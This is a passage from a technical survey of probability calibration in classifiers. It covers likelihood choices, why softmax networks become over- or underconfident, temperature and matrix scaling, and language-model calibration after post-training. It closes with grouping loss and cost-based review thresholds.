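Williams and colleagues compared their method with the Dirichlet-based method, logistic-softmax and others on three small and seven large UCI datasets. The table gives the NLL, then the ECE, for the six datasets with more than two classes, averaged over five random splits.

| Dataset | Classes | Test inputs | Logistic-softmax | Dirichlet-based | Log-ratio regression |
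|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 3 | 50 | 0.52, 0.36 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.06, 0.07 |
| New-thyroid | 3 | 50 | 0.44, 0.14 | 0.17, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.05 |
| Glass | 6 | 50 | 1.24, 0.26 | 0.90, 0.13 | 0.82, 0.13 |
| MoCap | 5 | 10,000 | 0.58, 0.22 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Drive | 11 | 10,000 | 0.69, 0.23 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Letter | 26 | 5,000 | 1.47, 0.48 | 0.12, 0.04 | 0.16, 0.04 |

The two regression methods are nearly tied. Williams and colleagues write that theirs had the lowest ECE on all three small datasets, but it ties with the Dirichlet-based method on Wine and Glass when rounded to two decimals. Such small differences mean little with only 50 test inputs, because even a perfectly calibrated model with the confidences of the earlier three-class example would have an average ECE of about 0.11. On the four large two-class datasets, both methods had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.04.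 On artificial data, log-ratio regression was better calibrated than the Dirichlet-based method with 4 to 32 classes, but worse with more than 64.

The ECE values of 0.05 on Drive are probably too high. Both regression methods had an accuracy of 99% and an NLL of 0.02 there. An NLL that low requires an average confidence of at least 0.98, so by the usual formula the ECE should be no more than about 0.03. The software may have measured each gap from the centre of the bin (0.95 for the top bin) instead of from the mean confidence. With ten bins, this would change the ECE by at most 0.05, so it couldn't explain the much larger errors of logistic-softmax.

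Those errors are at least partly underconfidence. On Wine, logistic-softmax was right 98% of the time, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.02 of its ECE of 0.36. The ECE was much higher on Letter, which has 26 classes, than on the two-class datasets, where it was between 0.05 and 0.10. This fits the ceiling of 2/(K + 1), though the datasets differ in other ways.

Logistic-softmax did much better in the 2019 comparison, where it was about as well calibrated as the softmax and usually had a better NLL than robust-max. Williams and colleagues didn't test robust-max, so their results don't overturn the NLL finding. But their results show that logistic-softmax isn't a safe default, especially with many classes.

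Their comparison may also have put logistic-softmax at a disadvantage. They gave every model a prior mean of zero, whereas Snell and Zemel had found it important to learn the mean for this likelihood. Ke and colleagues' results suggest that a negative mean and a lower temperature would help, so a fairer test would include both.

### Does the softmax expect too many wrong labels?

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that even the softmax likelihood can misrepresent how noisy the labels are. They study Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights instead of using a single trained setting.

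Suppose that before seeing the label of a training input, the model considers every vector of class probabilities equally plausible. This is a Dirichlet distribution with all K parameters equal to 1. One label raises the parameter of its class to 2, so the expected probability of that class becomes

$$\frac{2}{K+1}$$

With 100 classes, the model is only about 2% confident in a label it has just been given. This is far too low for a carefully labelled image collection, where nearly every label is right. The formula matches the logistic-softmax ceiling only by coincidence.

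One remedy is tempering, which raises the likelihood to the power 1/T. At T = 0.01, each label counts as a hundred identical labels, and the expected probability rises to 101/200, or 50.5%. The other remedy uses Milios and colleagues' Dirichlet parameters, 1 + α for the labelled class and α for each of the others. With α = 0.01, this also gives 50.5%. Kapoor and colleagues interpret this second approach as an ordinary softmax likelihood with a prior that favours confident predictions at the training inputs.

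They tested both remedies with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The softmax likelihood needed a temperature of about 0.001 to reach its best accuracy, while the Dirichlet version came close to its best accuracy without tempering. This supports their account, but accuracy is only indirect evidence about calibration.

The 2% figure depends on treating all probability vectors as equally plausible, separately for each input. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a real prior over network weights implies a different distribution over these vectors, which may make the model more or less confident. The model's confidence also depends on the labels of similar inputs. If 100 similar images share the same class probabilities and all have the same label, the calculation gives 101/200 again, without any tempering. A softmax model can therefore become confident where neighbouring labels agree, while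 it remains uncertain where they don't.

Other researchers have explained the benefit of tempering differently. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Izmailov and others, which found no such benefit without data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. Kapoor and colleagues explain this in a way that fits their own view, arguing that when each image has several altered copies, the usual training procedure gives each copy only a fraction of a label's weight, which softens the likelihood further. But the finding also suggests that the plain softmax can be adequate without augmentation.

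Wenzel and others (2020) also object that a tempered softmax isn't a proper likelihood, because its values no longer sum to one over the classes. Kapoor and colleagues reply that treating each label as several repeated observations is valid. This is reasonable when the labels are known to be reliable, but where classes overlap, counting one ambiguous label a hundred times would make the model overconfident in it.

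Kapoor and colleagues also write that classification offers no direct way to state how noisy the labels are, which is true of the standard softmax. However, robust-max has had a parameter for label noise, ε, since 2011, though its value is the same for all inputs.

### The likelihoods compared

The table covers the likelihoods from this section and the previous two. The second column assumes that the scores are known exactly, and the third gives the error most often found in the evidence.

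| Likelihood | Probabilities it can represent | Usual direction of error | What governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviside, no noise | Only 0 and 1 | Overconfident where classes overlap | Nothing, unless noise is added |
| Robust-max | Two fixed values | Overconfident where classes overlap | ε |
| Multinomial probit (Heaviside with noise) | Any between 0 and 1 | Overconfident if inference takes the logarithm before averaging over the noise | Noise variance relative to the scores |
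| Softmax | Any between 0 and 1 | No fixed direction in GP models; possibly underconfident in Bayesian networks trained with augmentation | Scale of the scores, or temperature |
| Logistic-softmax | Any, but high confidence needs the other scores well below 0 | Underconfident, more so with many classes | Prior mean and temperature |
| One-vs-each | Any, after normalising | Overconfident before training, often well calibrated after it | Possibly the weight given to each comparison, which Snell and Zemel left for future work |
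| Gaussian, fitted to labels | Fitted values can fall outside 0 to 1 | Underconfident after training | Noise variance, or Platt scaling afterwards |
| Dirichlet-based | Any between 0 and 1 | Small errors; overconfident if α is too small for the overlap | α |
| Log-ratio regression | Any between 0 and 1 | Small errors; overconfident if λ is too close to 1 for the overlap | λ |

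## Why do softmax neural networks become overconfident, and what repairs it?

A softmax can represent any probability between 0 and 1, but training makes many networks that use it overconfident. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up its latent scores keeps lowering the training loss, even if the network gets no better at classifying new inputs. The usual repair, temperature scaling, shrinks the scores after training. It can correct the average confidence, but it can't separate easy inputs from hard ones if the network gives them the same scores.

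### How training enlarges the scores

Networks usually learn by minimising the NLL on the training data. Suppose a training example belongs to class 1 and has scores 4, 1 and 0. The softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.936, so the loss is 0.066. Doubling the scores leaves the predicted class the same but raises the probability to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003. If the true class has the highest score on every training example, multiplying all the scores by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss.

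A few training mistakes are enough to stop this growth. Suppose a two-class network always puts its chosen class ahead by a gap of g and is right on 95% of the training examples. Its average loss is

$$0.95\log(1+e^{-g}) + 0.05\log(1+e^{g})$$

The loss is lowest at g = 2.94, where the confidence is 0.95. With a larger gap, the loss would rise more on the mistakes than it fell on the other examples. The training loss is therefore lowest when the confidence matches the accuracy on the training data.

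Large networks can classify nearly all their training examples correctly but do worse on new inputs. If a network is 100% accurate on its training data with confidence near 1, it is well calibrated on that data. If its accuracy falls to 75% on new inputs while its confidence stays near 1, it is overconfident by almost 0.25. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) divides the problem in the same way, because the calibration error on test data can't exceed the calibration error on training data plus the difference between the two errors.

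Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues add that easy examples keep contributing to the loss even when they are classified with high confidence. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the true class and the other classes, which may improve accuracy but also inflates confidence.

In the earlier region with 12 A labels and 8 B labels, the form of the robust-max likelihood prevents a model from giving A a probability of 0.6 when it is certain which score is highest. The softmax likelihood allows 0.6, and a softmax model would predict it if its scores were the same throughout the region. But a large network can lower its training loss by fitting each label separately, with a high score for A at 12 inputs and for B at the other 8. At new inputs nearby, it will then often be confident in one class or the other, although A's true probability is 0.6.

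### The networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in 2017. A 2005 study had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks, but most of the networks Guo's team tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100.

Guo and colleagues varied the design of their networks to see what affected calibration. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE. So did networks with batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network during training, and networks with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. More weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. They don't claim that these factors cause miscalibration, but the results fit the explanation above, since the factors all affect how easily a network can fit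 its training data or enlarge its scores.

They also followed a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its NLL on the test images rose because its probabilities got worse.

Shallow networks can also become miscalibrated during training. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer on the MNIST digits. Its ECE on test images began to rise after 20 passes through the training data, while its test error was still falling.

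### Later image classifiers are often underconfident

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two of the newer families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, and they kept this advantage after temperature scaling. Neither network size nor the amount of pretraining data fully explained it. For one network, a 300-fold increase in pretraining data left the ECE after temperature scaling at about 0.018. But longer pretraining made models more accurate and worse calibrated, much as Guo and colleagues had seen. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters, but they didn't establish how.

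Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer, widely used image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation, so results from ImageNet may not carry over to other tasks.

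Label smoothing can make a network underconfident. It takes a small amount from the true class's training target of 1 and divides it equally among all classes, including the true one. With four classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the true class is 0.925. The loss is then lowest when the true class's score is 3.6 above each of the others, so minimizing it doesn't make the scores grow without limit. But a network that reaches this target has a confidence of only 0.925, so it is underconfident if it is right 99% of the time.

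*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports this pattern in networks that sort brain scans into four classes (three types of tumour and no tumour). All the label-smoothed networks were underconfident on the validation data, and temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68, which enlarge the scores, gave the best fit.

Models that match images to written descriptions can also be underconfident. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports this for two such models, CLIP and SigLIP, and raises their confidence with a temperature fitted without labels. It chooses the temperature that brings their predictions closest to those of a second classifier, so the result depends on how well calibrated that classifier is.

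### Language models after post-training

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question is also a softmax classifier. Its classes are the answer letters, and its latent scores are the scores it gives those letters as the next piece of text. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the results for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format.

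| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Post-training improved accuracy but worsened calibration in every model. The average ECE rose by 0.158. It still rose by 0.131 when the post-trained models answered without the chat format, so the format accounts for only a small part of the increase.

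These figures probably cover only the probability of the chosen answer, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they used the probabilities of all four options. They report a Brier score of 0.416 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, and at its accuracy an average over all four options couldn't exceed about 0.32. If the figures do cover only the chosen answer, Gemma 3 4B was almost certain of nearly every answer but got 42% of them wrong. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

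A likely reason is that some kinds of post-training don't use a proper scoring rule. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Under the NLL, the best probability for A is 0.6. Now suppose that the model instead picks A with probability p and earns a reward of 1 whenever its pick is right. Its expected reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

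This is highest at p = 1. It is a straight line, like the one that pushed the robust-max model's probabilities to the extremes under variational inference.

Two experiments support this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with a proper loss and were fairly well calibrated. The third was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a step that doesn't use a proper loss, and it was significantly miscalibrated.

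Fine-tuning can at least partly reverse the loss of calibration caused by earlier post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from a version of Qwen3 4B that had already been through reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on example answers gave an average ECE of 0.034, while more reinforcement learning on the same tasks gave 0.135.

Post-training has a similar effect when models write their own answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that post-training raised the ECE of one 12-billion-parameter model from 0.017 to 0.264 on 22,267 factual queries. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes such miscalibration partly to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer and so favour confident guessing.

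A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a possible answer and measured the probability the models gave to its being true. This probability was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the ECE by 0.098 on average, without retraining.

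### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all latent scores by one positive number T before the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.936 to 0.736. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

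To find T, one uses held-out data:

1. Run the trained network on the held-out examples and store its latent scores.
2. For a trial value of T, divide the scores by T, apply the softmax and compute the NLL.
3. Adjust T until the NLL is as low as possible.
4. Use this T for all new inputs.

Guo and colleagues report that the search takes about ten iterations and a fraction of a second. Setting the derivative of the NLL to zero shows what the best T achieves:

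$$\sum_i f_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k q_{ik}\, f_{ik}$$

The left side is the sum of the true classes' scores. The right side is the sum expected if the rescaled probabilities were correct.

For example, suppose every held-out input has the scores 4, 1 and 0 in some order. The highest-scoring class is correct 70% of the time, the middle one 20% and the lowest 10%, so the true class's average score is 3.0. The original probabilities imply an average of 3.79. At T = 2.2, the implied average is 3.0 and the confidence is 0.705, close to the accuracy of 0.70. The match isn't exact because T is a single number fitted to the frequencies of all three classes.

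On the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It also works on newer, underconfident networks. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. The method depends on later inputs resembling the held-out ones.

Fitting the temperature can fail in the same way as training did. If the network is right on every held-out example, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the confidence goes to 1. The brain-scan networks came close to this, with 98–99% accuracy on the validation data, but they were less accurate on the test data. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs, but it left the test NLL and Brier score unchanged or slightly worse because the temperatures made the test predictions too extreme.

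### Corrections with more parameters

Some methods can also correct opposite errors in different classes, which temperature scaling can't. They replace the scores **f** by

$$W\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$$

and then apply the softmax. Here W is a K × K matrix and **b** is a vector with one constant per class. The methods differ in how much freedom they give W and **b**:

- **Vector scaling** gives each class its own multiplier and constant. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, adding 0.5 to the second one raises that class's probability from 0.24 to 0.35.
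- **Matrix scaling** also lets each class's new score depend on the old scores of all the others. It can therefore shift probability between two classes that the network tends to confuse.
- **Dirichlet calibration**, which Kull and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the same formula to the logarithms of the class probabilities, so it works for any classifier that gives probabilities. It adds a penalty that keeps the constants and the links between classes small.

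All three methods can change the predicted class, and they need more held-out data. For 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images. Matrix scaling raised the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.53% to 25.49%. Vector scaling lowered it to 1.32%, about the same as temperature scaling, and the multipliers it learned were nearly equal across classes.

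Guo and colleagues concluded that simple corrections work best. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues argue in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2026, first released in November 2025) that flexible corrections are worth using if properly controlled. They show that even for logistic regression on Gaussian classes with different variances, the exact correction involves the squares of the scores, which none of the methods above includes. Matrix scaling is enough if the classes have the same covariance matrix.

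The method starts with temperature scaling and then fits W and **b** with separate penalties on the class multipliers, the links between classes and the constants. The penalties get weaker as the number of held-out examples grows, so the result stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data and can use the whole matrix when there is more.

They tested it on the stored predictions of seven types of model on 65 tabular datasets with more than two classes. Three train-test splits per dataset gave 1,365 experiments. The table shows the average change in test NLL and the change for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Negative numbers are improvements.

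| Method | Numbers to fit for 100 classes | Tabular data | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | −0.015 | −0.602 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | −0.005 | −0.598 |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | +0.064 | +35.4 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 10,100 | −0.009 | +0.400 |
| Structured matrix scaling | 10,101 | −0.021 | −0.608 |

Plain matrix scaling made the NLL worse on almost half the tabular datasets and performed very badly on CIFAR-100. Structured matrix scaling was the only method significantly better than all the others on the tabular data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dirichlet calibration, because Berta and colleagues used one default penalty for it to save time, while its inventors recommend tuning the penalty for each dataset.

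On most of the image networks, structured matrix scaling was only slightly better than temperature scaling. The largest difference was for the small LeNet network on CIFAR-100, where structured matrix scaling lowered the NLL by 0.273 and temperature scaling by 0.134. Temperature scaling is therefore still a reasonable first choice for image networks, and structured matrix scaling is worth trying when there is enough held-out data to check whether it helps.

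The implementation can matter as much as the choice of method. Guo and colleagues' original code for temperature scaling raised the NLL by 0.028 on average, because its search for T sometimes failed to converge. They have since fixed the code.

To protect against overfitting, Wenger and colleagues place a Gaussian process prior on one function that transforms the scores of all classes. The prior assumes the classifier is already calibrated, and the function departs from that assumption only where the held-out labels provide evidence against it.

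### When recalibration makes a good model worse

In January 2026, Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers. All the tasks had two classes, so the results apply only indirectly to multi-class networks. The table shows the three methods that improved the NLL on average.

| Method | Average change in NLL | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
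| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Beta calibration is like Platt scaling but can bend the curve differently near 0 and near 1. Venn–Abers fits isotonic regression twice for each new input, once with each possible label, and combines the two results. The other two methods, isotonic regression and Pearsonify, made the NLL worse on average.

Platt scaling helped in only about half the cases, so its good average must come from a minority of large improvements. The models that gained most were generally weak already. Some of the best models, including CatBoost (a decision-tree method) and TabICL (a pretrained network for tables), usually had a better NLL without recalibration.

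Part of that harm may come from the experiment's design. Manokhin and Grønhaug had to set aside some of each model's training data to recalibrate it, so the recalibrated models were trained on fewer examples. Anyone who recalibrates a model this way also loses training data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from the corrections themselves.

A simple precaution is to compare the NLL before and after recalibration on a third dataset that wasn't used for training or for fitting the correction. If the NLL doesn't improve, it is better to keep the original probabilities.

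### What recalibration can't repair

Suppose a network's confidence is 0.97 on every input. The network is right 60% of the time on the half where the classes overlap and 99% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 79.5%. Recalibration can lower the confidence to 0.795 everywhere, which makes the network perfectly calibrated for the top label. But recalibration uses only the scores, which are the same for both kinds of input, so it can't give them different confidences.

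| Confidence on hard and easy inputs | Overall gap from accuracy | NLL of the right-or-wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.97, before recalibration | 0.175 | 0.74 |
| 0.795 and 0.795, after recalibration | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 and 0.99, the true probabilities | 0 | 0.36 |

Small differences between the scores help temperature scaling only a little. Suppose a two-class network gives hard inputs a confidence of 0.96 and easy ones 0.98. The best temperature is 2.4, which changes these to 0.79 and 0.84. Isotonic regression could in principle map them to 0.60 and 0.99, but it would need many held-out labels, and the network would have to reliably score easy inputs above hard ones.

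*Safety-Flag* (2026) shows this limit in language models that decide whether online content is harmful. The general-purpose models were so overconfident that the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a two-class confidence of 0.9999 becomes 0.74. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But a platform that sends the least confident 10% of decisions to human reviewers sends the same items before and after the correction, so the error rate on the rest doesn't change.

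With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which inputs have higher confidence than others. For example, the scores 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.79, and the scores 1.2, 0 and −10 give 0.77. At T = 2 the confidences are 0.58 and 0.64, so the second input now has the higher confidence. The order changes because two other classes have substantial probability for the first input, but only one does for the second. This reordering uses information that was already in the scores.

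The held-out labels also limit how well recalibration works. Suppose 60% of annotators call a blurred photograph a cat, 40% call it a fox, and the dataset records only the majority's choice. Every such photograph is then labelled "cat", so recalibration pushes the probability of "cat" towards 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that common recalibration methods assume one definite label per input. It instead fits the correction to the spread of the annotators' answers, using the network's stored scores.

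### Changing the likelihood or the training instead

Recalibration is a poor remedy for a robust-max model. Dividing its latent scores by a temperature has no effect, because the likelihood depends only on their order. Correcting the final probabilities would not distinguish the clear region from the overlapping one in the earlier example, because the model gave A a probability of 0.9993 in both, and any correction would give both the same new value. The better remedy is to change the likelihood to a softmax, or to a Heaviside likelihood with noise and suitable inference, either of which can give the two regions different probabilities.

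The likelihood is usually adequate for a softmax network, but changing the training is worth considering if the network has memorised the labels of overlapping classes, because its scores are then a poor guide to which new inputs are ambiguous. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues mention two other reasons to change the training. There may be no spare labelled data for recalibration, or the network may later be trained on another task, in which case a correction to its final scores would be lost.

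The popular focal loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.936 keeps 0.4% of its loss, while one at p = 0.5 keeps 25%, so easy examples do little to enlarge the scores. But the focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule. In a two-class problem where the true probability is 0.9, the expected loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.69, so the focal loss can make a network underconfident even with unlimited data.

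In Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues' experiments, methods that changed a single loss trained stably and were well calibrated, but they were less accurate than methods that combined several losses in two phases. The two-phase methods were unstable in training and worse calibrated. The researchers' own loss, which adds an "unknown" class, balanced accuracy and calibration better.

More elaborate training doesn't necessarily improve calibration. In April 2026, Ray and Srivastava tested four auxiliary losses, including one that pushes class prototypes apart, with VOLTA, a classifier that compares an image's features with one learned prototype per class. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.0244 with all four losses and between 0.0225 and 0.0238 with any one removed. None of these differences was statistically significant. With only three training runs per version, the experiment could have missed a small benefit,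 but it gives no reason to add the losses.

One version without "adaptive temperature" had a much lower ECE, 0.0072, which is about as low as one could expect from a perfectly calibrated model on 10,000 images. The paper describes this version both as training with a fixed temperature and as leaving out the correction after training, so it is unclear which step had raised the ECE. A version with no temperature scaling at all had an ECE of 0.0385.

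In the main comparison, a simplified VOLTA had an ECE of 0.010, versus 0.027 for an ordinary network after temperature scaling. However, VOLTA used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the ordinary network was small and trained only on CIFAR-10. The better features may explain the difference, and a fair test would give both methods the same features.

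## When can a classifier's stated confidence be trusted?

A classifier's confidence is safe to act on if, for cases similar to the current one, it matches the classifier's accuracy at the confidence level where the decision changes. A low calibration error on a test set doesn't guarantee this, because the test set may mix easy and hard cases that share the same confidence, or it may differ from the cases that arrive later.

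### From confidence to a decision

A common rule is to accept answers with confidence above 0.9 and send the rest to a person. In the earlier table of 1,000 predictions, this rule accepts the 400 in the top bin and sends the other 600 for review. The accepted predictions have a mean confidence of 0.97, which implies 12 errors, but 60 are wrong.

The right threshold depends on costs. Suppose a wrong automatic answer costs c_error, a review costs c_review, and the reviewer is always right. If the classifier's answer is right with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p) × c_error on average. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

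$$p > 1 - \frac{c_{\text{review}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction without review is 0.9. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.85, because a review no longer removes every error.

The p in this formula is the true probability of a right answer, and an overconfident model overstates it. Count a review as 1 and an error as 10. Going by the stated confidences, the rule should cost 600 for reviews and 120 for errors, or 720 in total. It actually costs 600 for reviews and 600 for errors, or 1,200, while reviewing everything would cost only 1,000. (The top bin's accuracy is an average, so its most confident predictions may still be right more than 90% of the time. Finer bins would show whether a higher threshold could save money.)

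If the size of the overconfidence is known, users can correct for it by moving the threshold for accepting answers. Suppose a two-class network's logits are all twice as large as they should be. Doubling the logits squares the odds, so a stated confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to true odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. Accepting only answers with at least a 0.9 probability of being right therefore requires a threshold of about 0.988 on the stated confidence, or odds of 81 to 1. If the model is underconfident, the threshold has to move down instead, or people will spend time checking answers that were safe to accept.

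### Why a robust-max model defeats the rule

Moving the threshold helps only if the model is less confident on harder inputs. Where classes overlap, a robust-max model often isn't.

The table compares three models on 1,000 inputs from the earlier example, half from the clear region, where every label is A, and half from the overlapping region, where 60% of labels are A. All three models predict A for every input, so each is right 80% of the time. The table gives the total cost of following the cost-based rule with each model, again counting a review as 1.

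| Model | Confidence in the clear and overlapping regions | Cost if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-max, ε fixed at 0.001 | 0.9993 and 0.9993 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Robust-max, ε learned as 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 |
| True probabilities | 1 and 0.6 | 500 | 500 |

With ε = 0.001, the rule accepts all 1,000 answers, including 200 wrong ones. No other threshold would separate the two regions, because every answer has the same confidence, 0.9993. In practice, a few inputs near a class boundary or far from the training data would get a lower confidence and go to a reviewer.

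This is a worked calculation, but it fits Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato's 2017 comparison. On most datasets, the robust-max model had a much higher NLL than the Heaviside model at a similar error rate. Comparing only the error rates would have missed the robust-max model's confident mistakes.

### The same confidence can hide different risks

In the second row of the table, the model with a learned ε is calibrated for the top label, but its predictions at 0.8 mix cases that have a 60% chance of being right with cases that are certain to be right. When an error costs 4, the threshold is 0.75 and the rule accepts all of these predictions, although the half with a 60% chance should go to a reviewer.

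Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them do have cancer. But the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The cost of such mixing is called the grouping loss. For the Brier score of the confidence, the average score splits into three parts:

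$$\underbrace{E\big[(s-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\big[(c-q)^2\big]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E\big[q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

Here s is the stated confidence, c is the accuracy among all predictions with that confidence, and q is the true chance that the individual prediction is right. In the example with a confidence of 0.8, the three parts are 0, 0.04 and 0.12. A reliability diagram compares only s with c, so it can't show the second part.

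The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows q for a single input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound:

1. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence.
2. In each bin, use half of the data to fit a small decision tree that divides the inputs into regions with different accuracy.
3. Measure the accuracy of each region on the other half.
4. Compute how much the regions' accuracies vary within the bin, and subtract the variation due to chance and to the width of the bin.

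Fifteen image classifiers trained on ImageNet had little or no detectable grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most had a substantial amount on 30,000 images that showed the same kinds of object as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. Isotonic recalibration didn't remove it. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, had a good reliability diagram but was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other.

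A language model that assigned topics to questions showed the same pattern. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found no evidence of grouping loss on the five topics it had been trained on, but found some on five new ones. Calibration therefore seems a better guide to individual predictions on familiar data. The method for estimating grouping loss can miss differences within a region, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the loss is small.

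### Subgroups and second choices

The hidden groups may be groups of people. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, 900 for adults and 100 for children. If it is right for 828 of the adults and 72 of the children, its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. But its error rate is 8% for adults and 28% for children. A hospital would notice this only if it drew a separate diagram for children. *Beyond calibration* mentions a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration in every subgroup that can be identified efficiently.

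Few hospitals seem to check the calibration of models already in use. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* notes that only a few studies had assessed models after deployment. It examined whether a model's calibration had changed for different groups of patients since the Mount Sinai Health System in New York began using it.

A useful subgroup is one that people can recognise before they know the right answer. *Safety-Flag*, which benchmarks language models as content moderators, instead divides the items by their true label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. The contrast does show where the model makes mistakes, since it flagged 85% of the harmless items. But even a perfectly calibrated model would look miscalibrated when the items are divided this way. If it gives "harmful" a probability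 of 0.8 on 100 items, 80 of which are harmful, its accuracy is 100% on the harmful items and 0% on the harmless ones.

Decisions can also depend on the probabilities of classes other than the most likely one. Suppose a classifier labels skin lesions as harmless moles, melanomas or warts. Missing a melanoma has a loss of 100, a biopsy has a loss of 3, and mistaking a wart for a mole has no loss. A biopsy is then worthwhile whenever the probability of melanoma is above 0.03.

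| Mole | Melanoma | Wart | Expected cost without a biopsy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 8 | Biopsy |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2 | No biopsy |

The confidence is 0.90 in both rows, so the doctor can't use top-label calibration to decide which row to believe. This decision needs class-wise calibration for melanoma, especially near 0.03. If warts also had a cost, the decision would depend on two probabilities at once, and only full calibration would guarantee correct expected costs.

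### When the data change

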